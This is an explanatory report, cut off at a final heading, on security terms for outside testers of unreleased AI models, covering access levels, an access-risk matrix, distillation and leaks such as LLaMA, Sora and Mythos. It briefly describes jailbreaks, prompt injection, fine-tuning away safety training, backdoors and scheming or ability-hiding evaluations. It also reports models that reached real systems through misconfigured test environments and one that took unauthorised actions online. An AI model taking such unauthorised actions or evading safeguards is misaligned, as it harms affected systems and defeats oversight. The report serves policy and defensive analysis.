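# Security terms for outside testers of unreleased AI models

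## Who tests AI models before release, and on what terms

Companies that build large AI models usually let some outsiders use a new model before the public can. This is usually called pre-release access, and it can include unfinished versions. A nonprofit may test whether the model can break into computer networks, a government institute may test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and a hired chemist may try to talk it out of its refusals. Companies grant this access partly to catch what their own staff have missed and partly because few people will trust a company's claims about its own product. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them report conclusions.

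Giving outside testers access to an unreleased model creates a risk that the model, or secrets about it, will leak. Restrictions lower that risk but can also undermine the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous.

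### What a developer guards

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or computer code and produces a response. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which also includes the interface, data connections and safety filters that a company builds around the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert consulted 39 experts and wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google.

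A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, knowledge or filters, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Most companies with leading closed models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let other people's programs send requests and receive responses through an application programming interface (API). API access still carries risks, because a rival that records enough responses can train its own model to imitate the original (distillation), and a thief who steals an evaluator's login gets the same access as the evaluator.

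During training, engineers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. An early checkpoint may lack safety training that comes later, and sharing it reveals a product that the company has not announced. Testers want early checkpoints because some dangers arise inside the company, long before release. Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside evaluations often took place on the final checkpoint shortly before launch. However, in a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that three evaluation organisations had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as candidates for the final version.

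Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A tester can use it to find out what a determined user could get a model to do, and an attacker can use it to remove the model's refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model as an attacker would. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company then asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the training, because few organisations beyond the major developers have the machines and expertise for it.

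A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal shows little about what the model could do for someone who got round it. Testers therefore ask for a safeguards-off model, which answers even harmful requests. OpenAI calls this a "helpful-only" model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists it among the things evaluators need, along with the version the public will get and the ability to fine-tune. A safeguards-off model is also the version a criminal would most want. By default, OpenAI gives testers models meant for the public, and it gives deeper access only where an evaluation requires it.

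Developers also guard their training methods, internal test results, and the raw reasoning text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has shown that text to several evaluators so they could check whether models were hiding their abilities.

### The outsiders and what they want

External evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. All three have published reports on OpenAI models after the company reviewed the reports. External evaluators are meant to check a developer's claims using their own methods, so their independence matters a good deal, but it varies in practice. Anthropic holds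 that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the result.

In the autumn of 2026, some of these organisations began to work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Earlier outside testers had mostly probed models for abilities and loopholes, whereas embedded assessors also examine training, internal tests and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked at OpenAI for four months.

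People disagree about how much inside access these groups have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

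Government testers evaluate models to inform the state. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them so that officials know what to expect, and it can draw on national security expertise that a nonprofit lacks. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. It does not certify models as safe, because its staff think the science is too young for that. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. By November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gave its name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

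Contract red-teamers are individuals whom a developer engages, directly or through a vendor, to attack or probe a model. Before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model with its safeguards off. The panelists scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI calls this work "probing" and reserves "red teaming" for attacks on specific safeguards. The difference matters for security because testers who attack safeguards need a model that still has them, while the panel used one that would answer anything. In both cases, the developer is trusting individuals who often have no institutional security staff to support them.

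Early-access researchers and customers mostly want to use the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers LLaMA's weights, which soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, vets cybersecurity researchers and gives them more permissive models for defensive work.

### Three sorts of security term

Security terms are the conditions a developer places on access to keep the model, and sensitive information about it, from being leaked or stolen. Contractual terms cover confidentiality, data deletion and liability for a breach. Procedural terms include vetting people, training them and revoking their access when they leave. Technical terms require controls such as individual accounts, isolated computers and activity logs.

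A developer that wants an evaluator's access to stop on 1 June can use any of the three forms: it can write the date into the contract, have an employee review the list of open accounts each month, or issue credentials that expire automatically. The contract gives the developer grounds for complaint after a breach. The monthly check depends on the employee remembering to do it. Expiring credentials end access without anyone having to act, but they don't remove files the evaluator has already saved.

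Hurel and colleagues sort their recommended controls into these groups. They make the developer alone responsible for the technical controls, and have the developer and tester share responsibility for nearly everything else. This arrangement suits tests on the developer's servers, but works less well when a tester keeps sensitive records on its own machines, where the developer can't install anything. AISI, for example, runs regular penetration tests (attempted break-ins by authorized experts) on its own systems.

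### An engagement from first contact to closed account

The following case is invented, but many of its details have real counterparts. A developer called Calder plans to release a model in ten weeks and approaches Fenwick Lab, a nonprofit of twenty people that tests models for hacking ability.

Fenwick's director signs a non-disclosure agreement before Calder will name the model, and the two sides then negotiate how much access Fenwick will get. Fenwick wants a version with safeguards off, permission to fine-tune it and access to the model's internal workings. Calder offers queries through an API. They settle on queries to a late checkpoint, with safeguards on and off, and no fine-tuning. The most consequential decision of the engagement is probably how much access a test needs. The underlying question is whether Calder could have allowed the deeper tests without giving up control of the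 weights.

Calder then vets the people and the organisation. Fenwick submits six names and Calder approves five. Transluce accepted a similar condition from OpenAI, which may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Calder's security team also asks how Fenwick protects its laptops and who administers its servers. A nonprofit of this size cannot defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, so Calder has to decide what level of security it can reasonably require. With a freelance red-teamer, Calder would instead have to decide how far to look into the person's background and how much confidentiality to demand.

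Each of the five testers gets a named account, a hardware security key and access that ends in four weeks. They refer to the model by a code name. AISI also uses code names, one for the company and another for the exercise.

Fenwick spends three weeks running the model as an agent, able to type commands and use tools, against a simulated company network. AISI estimates that automated tests take a few days, tests with some manual work one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming several weeks, so three weeks is workable but tight. The simulated network must have no connection to the real one. The danger is practical. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed breaches of other companies' systems by their AI tools. Calder and Fenwick have to agree on who isolates the test environment,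 who monitors the test and who may stop it.

Calder and Fenwick also disagree about logs. Calder wants to record every query so that it can spot stolen accounts and attempts at distillation. Fenwick fears that its test questions will leak into the next model's training data, and that the model would then pass without being any safer. AISI asks developers for guarantees against logging to protect its evaluations, and OpenAI has agreed in some cases to retain no data. Calder settles for logging only the time and volume of each account's queries, not their content, which makes misuse harder to detect.

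By the end, Fenwick holds 30,000 transcripts of what the model wrote and did, some containing working attack code. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published class an unreleased model's outputs as the company's confidential information, even when an outside tester produced them. Calder's contract does the same. Fenwick puts the transcripts on an encrypted server that three people can open. One transcript shows the model finding an unknown flaw in widely used software, and Fenwick tells Calder that day. Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts set a deadline, in hours, for reporting dangerous capabilities to the developer.

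Fenwick sends Calder a draft report. Calder corrects two errors and removes a page about the model's success against one kind of defence. That page may contain a trade secret, or it may just be embarrassing. Someone must make the final decision about the page, and Fenwick needs to know whether it may tell readers that a page is missing. METR had secured that right before it wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

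Finally, the accounts expire, and Fenwick deletes the transcripts and confirms this in writing. Calder cannot easily verify the deletion. If another laboratory doubts the published result, no one, including Fenwick, can go back to the transcripts. Keeping them for a year would have helped resolve such doubts, but the attack code would have stayed on Fenwick's server during that time.

### When a customer gets the model early

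Suppose Calder also gives the model to a software company three weeks before launch so that the company can build a product on it. Hurel and colleagues define third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety or security by an organisation distinct from the developer. The software company is not a tester on that definition because, although it is distinct from Calder, it assesses little beyond whether its own product works. It may report faults, as any customer does, but it has no duty to report on whether the model is dangerous.

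The early customer still needs security terms, and a developer that leaves such customers out of its security planning understates its exposure. The customer's engineers hold credentials to an unreleased model, and a thief could steal those as easily as Fenwick's. The customer is safer than Fenwick in some respects, since it has no use for a version without safeguards and no wish to publish. But it may also connect the model to its own systems and give dozens of staff access, which adds risk. If Calder asked the company to spend a week attacking the safeguards and write up the results, the company would be an external evaluator for that week, because the role depends on the task. A developer that counts its early customers as outside testers therefore overstates the scrutiny its model has had.

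### Voluntary access and private contracts

Most of this access is still voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two government institutes as voluntary. When CAISI signed up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, the technology news site The Next Web noted that a company with a dangerous model could legally decline to submit it. The American tests of hacking ability that Rozen reported on are also voluntary, and the White House had not released their framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that September. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what this means in practice.

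The embedded programmes also depend on promises. Leading companies committed in September 2026 to giving outsiders employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's pilot as voluntary but objected that it fell short of what chief executive Sam Altman had pledged.

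Private contracts set the remaining terms. Hurel and colleagues call access decisions "ad hoc", and terms can differ even between evaluators working with the same company. OpenAI gives Transluce six weeks of access and Apollo Research four months. Transluce may ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Outsiders cannot count on other testers to disclose as much, because the contract excerpts OpenAI has published require testers to keep the terms of the agreement confidential.

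## What can go wrong when an outsider is given access

Hurel and colleagues, in their paper for RUSI, distinguish between adversarial exploitation, unintentional compromise and model misbehaviour. Adversarial exploitation is deliberate abuse of access, such as when a spy steals a tester's password. Unintentional compromise is accidental, such as when a tester leaves transcripts in a public folder, though a rival who finds them gains just as much as a spy would. Model misbehaviour is harm the model causes by itself, such as breaking into a real company's network during a hacking test.

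Each cause needs its own remedy. Background checks may catch a dishonest tester but won't fix a badly configured network, and staff training won't restrain the model. The causes can also combine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that reached real computer systems because an outside test environment was misconfigured, and another model that took unauthorised actions after UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Hurel and colleagues focus mostly on harm that people cause or make possible, rather than on model misbehaviour.

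### Seven risks and one outcome

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories. In model theft, someone gets a working copy of the model by taking the weights or by distillation. In capability reconstruction, someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one. The paper gives the example of a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing details of the company's AI supercomputing centres. A tester with only an API account learns little about how a model was built, but the embedded assessors at OpenAI, who examine how the company trains its models, could learn much more.

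Model manipulation means changing the model itself. An attacker might poison its training data, fine-tune away its safety training or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The change lasts and affects everyone who later uses the altered model. But a tester who fine-tunes through a developer's API normally alters a separate copy, so the public is at risk only if the developer confuses the two copies or an attacker gains access to the main one.

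In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety training. The model itself doesn't change, and the effect ends with the session. Hurel and colleagues put prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads, in the same category. Developers hire many testers to jailbreak their models, so the risk is that a working jailbreak gets out before the developer has fixed the weakness. A tester given a model with its safeguards off doesn't need a jailbreak, and neither does anyone who steals that tester's login.

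Accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence are familiar risks on any office network. Accidental exposure is an unintended leak, such as a storage folder left open to the internet. Credential compromise means that an attacker gets a tester's login. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported case from April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Access persistence means that someone exploits an account that still works after the engagement has ended. Like credential compromise, it makes every other risk worse.

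Hurel and colleagues add weaponisation as an outcome, in which someone uses the model's abilities to do real harm, such as automating a cyberattack. That person may have obtained access honestly. Their example is a criminal who used Anthropic's Claude Code, a publicly sold product, to develop and sell ransomware.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

How likely each risk is depends on what the tester can do with the model. Hurel and colleagues set this out in a grid that they call the Access–Risk Matrix, with types of access down the side and risks along the top. "High" means that the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps appreciably but is not the main way. "Low" means that it contributes little or only indirectly. These are their ratings for querying a model, reading its internals and changing its internals:

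| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | n/a |
| Model manipulation | n/a | n/a | High |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | n/a | High |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Medium | Medium | High |

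Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when a tester can read a model's internals, because these can include the weights, whereas a tester who can only query the model has to imitate it from its answers. They rate the theft risk as only medium when a tester can change the internals, presumably because the tester can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers without seeing the weights, but they consider this write access the riskiest type overall. They also rate access to training data as high risk for both reconstruction and accidental exposure, which matters for embedded assessors.

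The matrix is too coarse to decide many real requests. "Reading internals" covers everything from a few selected activations (the numbers a model computes while it works on an input) to the complete weights. A tester who sees some activations through the developer's own software can't steal the model, yet the matrix has the same theft rating for this as for access to the complete weights. It also has no separate row for models with their safeguards turned off, even though these appeal to criminals.

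The paper gives the number of access types as six in its summary and seven in its main text, while its matrix has eight rows because it splits training data from evaluation data. This inconsistency is harmless, but another is more serious. Access to a model's tools and connections can include login tokens, and an earlier table lists credential compromise among the risks of this access, but the matrix marks that risk as not applicable to it.

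### What the ratings rest on

The ratings are expert judgements. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with AI company staff, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy researchers. Including separate consultations, 39 experts took part. Participants and some additional experts reviewed drafts in early 2026. Expert judgement was a sensible starting point because companies disclose few incidents. RUSI says that some of the threats are hypothetical and calls the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive".

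Google, which supported the project by Hurel and colleagues, decides which outsiders may test its models. That is a conflict of interest, but it does not seem to have biased the conclusions towards secrecy, because their first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

The thin evidence is a bigger problem, since many of the paper's examples have nothing to do with evaluators. Its example of manipulation is WormGPT, a criminal chatbot built from a freely downloadable model, but the paper covers only closed models. For access persistence, the paper cites a contractor that accidentally left a folder of Anthropic-related guidance open to anyone. Meta's LLaMA leak is more relevant because it began with approved researchers.

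The matrix cites research for some ratings, such as work showing that fine-tuning can strip a model of its safety training. This research proves that an attack is possible but not that testers often carry it out or suffer it. The columns for credential compromise and access persistence contain no citations, even though the authors call managing credentials and revoking access core protections. Experience in cybersecurity makes those two risks plausible, but it doesn't show whether "medium" or "high" is the right rating. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, an earlier matrix from the Institute for Security and Technology, also relied on closed working groups, a survey and interviews, so it can't supply the missing evidence.

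The ratings also leave out government regulators and law enforcement. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a later commentary, treats government access separately from access by independent evaluators. A developer dealing with UK AISI or CAISI would need to reassess the risks, because a state body has different protections and faces different adversaries. When the evaluator is private, the matrix works best as a checklist of questions for the developer to ask before granting access.

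### Copying a model through a tester's account

The medium rating for theft by querying can be checked with some arithmetic, because it depends on how many outputs a thief would need.

In the original form of distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next word. Companies rarely reveal those probabilities, so a rival usually fine-tunes its own model on the text of the teacher's answers. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), what the student learns this way remains tied to the prompts and answers in the training set.

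Some testers see more than customers do. A grey-box tester may get the model's output probabilities, and several evaluators have read OpenAI models' raw reasoning. That reasoning is valuable to anyone trying to copy a model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek produced training data of this kind by asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers.

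A serious copying campaign can involve millions of exchanges with a model. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, judged in his Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated that the other two companies had gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion.

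An ordinary evaluation is much smaller. METR (2026) uses 228 tasks to measure how long a task a model can complete, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that each model attempts each task about eight times, which makes roughly 1,800 runs. Government tests can use more text. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens for each. The total could reach a billion tokens, but the model probably wrote only a small part of them, because a model working as an agent keeps rereading its earlier steps.

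Fenwick, the invented nonprofit from the earlier example, ended its three weeks with 30,000 transcripts. If each has 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the range Lambert assumed for one exchange with Claude, Fenwick holds 300 to 750 million tokens, or between 1.5 and 4 per cent of Olmo 3's training set. That is far too little to copy a general-purpose model, and even a full set would only be the first step. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes training sets of about a million prompts, followed by a long process in which the student model improves through its own attempts.

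People disagree about how much rivals gain from even the large distillation campaigns. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A month earlier, Lambert had argued that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3. The dispute matters little to Fenwick, because the agencies are describing millions of exchanges.

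Copying a single skill takes much less data. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 tasks on websites, such as managing an online shop. They then fine-tuned a small open model on the 2,322 successful attempts. The small model's success rate on a standard test of such tasks rose from 31 to 41.5 per cent, closing about half the gap with Gemini, which scored 51.2 per cent. The training answers totalled about 31 million characters, or roughly 8 million tokens.

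Fenwick has more than ten times as many transcripts, and they concern hacking, an ability that Calder, the model's developer, particularly wants to contain. Training on them would probably make a small model noticeably better at the kinds of attack Fenwick tested. There are two reasons to expect a smaller gain than Lù and Reddy achieved. An evaluation repeats a limited number of tasks, whereas their 3,000 tasks were all separate. Harder skills also copied less well. On a set of long office tasks, their student closed only about a fifth of the gap. A medium rating for theft therefore seems fair for a narrow skill but too high for the whole model.

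Once Calder releases the model, a rival can query it through ordinary or fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A thief who uses Fenwick's account gains a head start of a few weeks, plus anything the public never gets, such as raw reasoning or answers from the model with its safeguards off.

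Calder would struggle to spot a small theft of model outputs. Anthropic's warning signs are huge volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts and a focus on abilities that are valuable for training. An honest hacking evaluation looks much the same, apart from the volume. Calder logs only the time and volume of queries, so it would notice a thief who took a million outputs but could easily miss one who added 3,000 tasks to a busy week.

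A limit on the number of queries would rule out the larger theft, and it would barely restrict Fenwick if Calder set it at a few times what the test needs. Limiting the tokens in each attempt could damage the test. UK AISI caps its narrower tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and says the cap understates what models can do. It expects that models in its simulated network attacks would still improve beyond 100 million tokens. Neither limit protects the transcripts already on Fenwick's server, and a thief who wanted only the hacking skill could take those without querying the model.

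## Leaks from early-access and researcher programmes

In the best-known leaks from early access, someone with permission to use a model apparently passed on the model itself or a way of using it. Nobody seems to have broken into the developer's own systems. This happened to Meta, Mistral and OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, and reportedly to Anthropic in 2026. Most of the people involved were researchers, artists or customers rather than safety testers, but their terms of access were much like a tester's.

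### LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Google and OpenAI kept comparable models on their own servers, but Meta let researchers download the weights if it approved their application, under a licence for non-commercial research. In early March someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and they spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Nobody has publicly established who posted the link or why.

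Meta relied mainly on its approval process and the licence, and neither could stop a researcher who had the files from copying them. In a letter that June (US Senate, 2023), senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what technical safeguards it had used. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API or in a restricted environment under its own control, either of which would have kept the weights on Meta's machines.

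The senators argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread. This was reasonable, since anyone could apply for access. ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* describes LLaMA as available on request through Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The senators' evidence of harm was weaker. LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But the actual uses they listed were automated conversations on Tinder and a Stanford chatbot called Alpaca, which its makers withdrew after it gave wrong and troubling answers.

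Meta asked some websites, including GitHub, to remove copies of LLaMA or tools for downloading it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to comment on a Senate letter about the leak but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. In July 2023, within five months of the leak, Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, giving up most of the restrictions that the leaker had broken. LLaMA is therefore a poor guide to what a leak would cost a company that earns its money by keeping its weights secret.

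### Mistral, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the model used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French developer, and people began to suspect it was Mistral's. It also came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it.

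The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its weights were stored less precisely so that the model could run on a smaller computer. Its file name implied that the model had 70 billion weights, which would take up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight but only 35 at four bits, small enough for a cheap memory stick. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its model or trace a copy to a particular customer. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped him find the source. A watermark may deter an employee who knows about it, but it can't prevent copying.

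Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand a takedown. He had little reason to worry, because by his account this was an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 so that a few customers could start work quickly, and had distributed quite openly. Even so, it beat Mistral Medium, then the company's strongest model, in some tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch announced no new terms for early customers.

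### Sora, November 2024

OpenAI first showed Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, in February 2024. Over the following months it gave red-teamers and hundreds of artists and film-makers early access. The weights stayed on OpenAI's servers, so the participants could copy only the videos they made. On 26 November a group of them put up a page on Hugging Face where anyone could type a description and get a video, apparently through the group's own access.

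The leak was a protest. In an open letter, the artists complained that OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red-teamers and creative partners, then used them as unpaid labour and publicity for a company valued at $150 billion. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They said they were not against artists using AI.

OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists after about three hours. It replied that participation was voluntary and that artists didn't have to give feedback or use the tool. On 9 December it released a version of Sora to paying customers, about two weeks after the protesters had given the public access.

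The approval rule was a security term, and resentment of it helped cause the breach. A developer that tightens its control over what testers may share should allow for such resentment, particularly when it doesn't pay them. An evaluation firm might feel a similar grievance if a developer blocked its report, but it would have more to lose by breaking the terms than an artist who wasn't counting on another invitation, because it would probably never get access again.

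### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking. In testing, the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and written working attacks on them. Anthropic offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and reports around 40 further organisations.

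Two weeks later, a news report alleged that outsiders had been using the model since the day it was announced. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", but did not confirm that the access had taken place. It said it had found no sign of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the allegation, relying on documents and one unnamed person. That person said a handful of members of a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access at that moment. The claims about when and how the group first got in, and what it used the model for, depend much more on the person's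 word.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes how the group reportedly gained access. One forum member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's and had valid credentials. The group combined these with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up, to work out where Anthropic hosted the model. If that is right, the credentials gave access to more than the contractor's work required, and Anthropic was relying partly on the model's unpublished location to keep outsiders out. The unnamed person also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would suggest the same fault, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. The Next Web attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor that held credentials.

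The group's reported behaviour looks harmless. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions that members built simple websites as tests, and Gizmodo's *Some unknown group is reportedly using Claude Mythos without permission* quotes the source as saying that they liked playing with new models. SiliconANGLE adds that the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The group may have had both motives. A developer that watches only for dangerous requests would miss users who make none. To catch such users, it would have to look for signs that several people were sharing one login.

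Commentators soon went further than the evidence. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026) that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) asked why anyone should assume that foreign intelligence agencies had not done the same. That is a fair question about how strong the protections were, but it isn't evidence that an agency used the model. In June the news site Semafor reported that fear of Chinese access had contributed to new American export restrictions on Anthropic's models. Punto Informatico's *Anche la Cina ha avuto accesso a Mythos di Anthropic?* notes that the White House did not confirm this, and that an Anthropic spokesperson said officials had never mentioned China when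 discussing the restrictions with the company.

Punto Informatico also reports that Anthropic cut off the forum group's access after two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but took this from Bloomberg's 21 April report, so the two accounts may not conflict.

#### Was the contractor an evaluator?

SiliconANGLE describes the contractor as a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, but other accounts are less specific. Anthropic mentioned only a vendor, and VKTR, a technology news site, refers to a contractor that provides services to Anthropic. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* links the activity to an external development platform.

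These descriptions are compatible, and the contractor probably did some kind of evaluation. But in this industry "evaluation" can mean many kinds of work. Many contractors employ people to score a model's answers for accuracy or style, which is very different from testing whether the model could help an attacker. None of these accounts shows that the contractor was checking Mythos for dangers, or that the forum member was involved in such work.

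#### More partners, not fewer

In June, after the leak, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to a Reuters report cited in VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions*. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to continue the programme.

The risk of a leak depends heavily on the number of users. Lindner thought a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose 2,000 people can use a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing it improperly. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. For the five testers Calder approved at Fenwick in the earlier example, it is about 0.5 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the reported leak came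 through a contractor rather than a partner company. Still, a large customer programme carries a greater risk than a small group of testers, unless the testers are far less trustworthy than the customers' employees.

### Oceanus, June 2026

According to TestingCatalog's *Anthropic started red teaming new Mythos models* (2026), the name of an unannounced model, Claude Oceanus, appeared in Anthropic's developer console on 3 June 2026, and red-teamers, whose job was to attack the model, reportedly got access at about the same time. By 5 June people were posting what they described as the model's outputs on social media.

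Cyber Security News (2026) reported that, within hours of the model reaching the red-teamers, an unidentified person had allegedly resold access to it through a proxy service based in China. The service passes customers' requests to a model through accounts that the customers don't own. Access cost $16 per million input tokens, well above Anthropic's usual rates. Anthropic then reportedly paused access for the wider group of red-teamers while it investigated.

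When VPNCentral reviewed the claims, Anthropic had not publicly confirmed the model, the resale or the pause. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes resellers in a Beijing office building who openly advertise Claude and ChatGPT and take payment in yuan. But those resellers use ordinary accounts registered abroad, so their existence doesn't show that a red-teamer sold an account. A reseller could also have put the new model's name on an older one, since VPNCentral warns that proxies sometimes substitute one model for another.

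If the report is true, the motive was profit, which is easier to limit than curiosity or anger. At the reported price, reselling a billion input tokens would bring in $16,000, so a cap on each tester's usage would limit resale as well as copying.

### Why an account can be closed and a copy cannot

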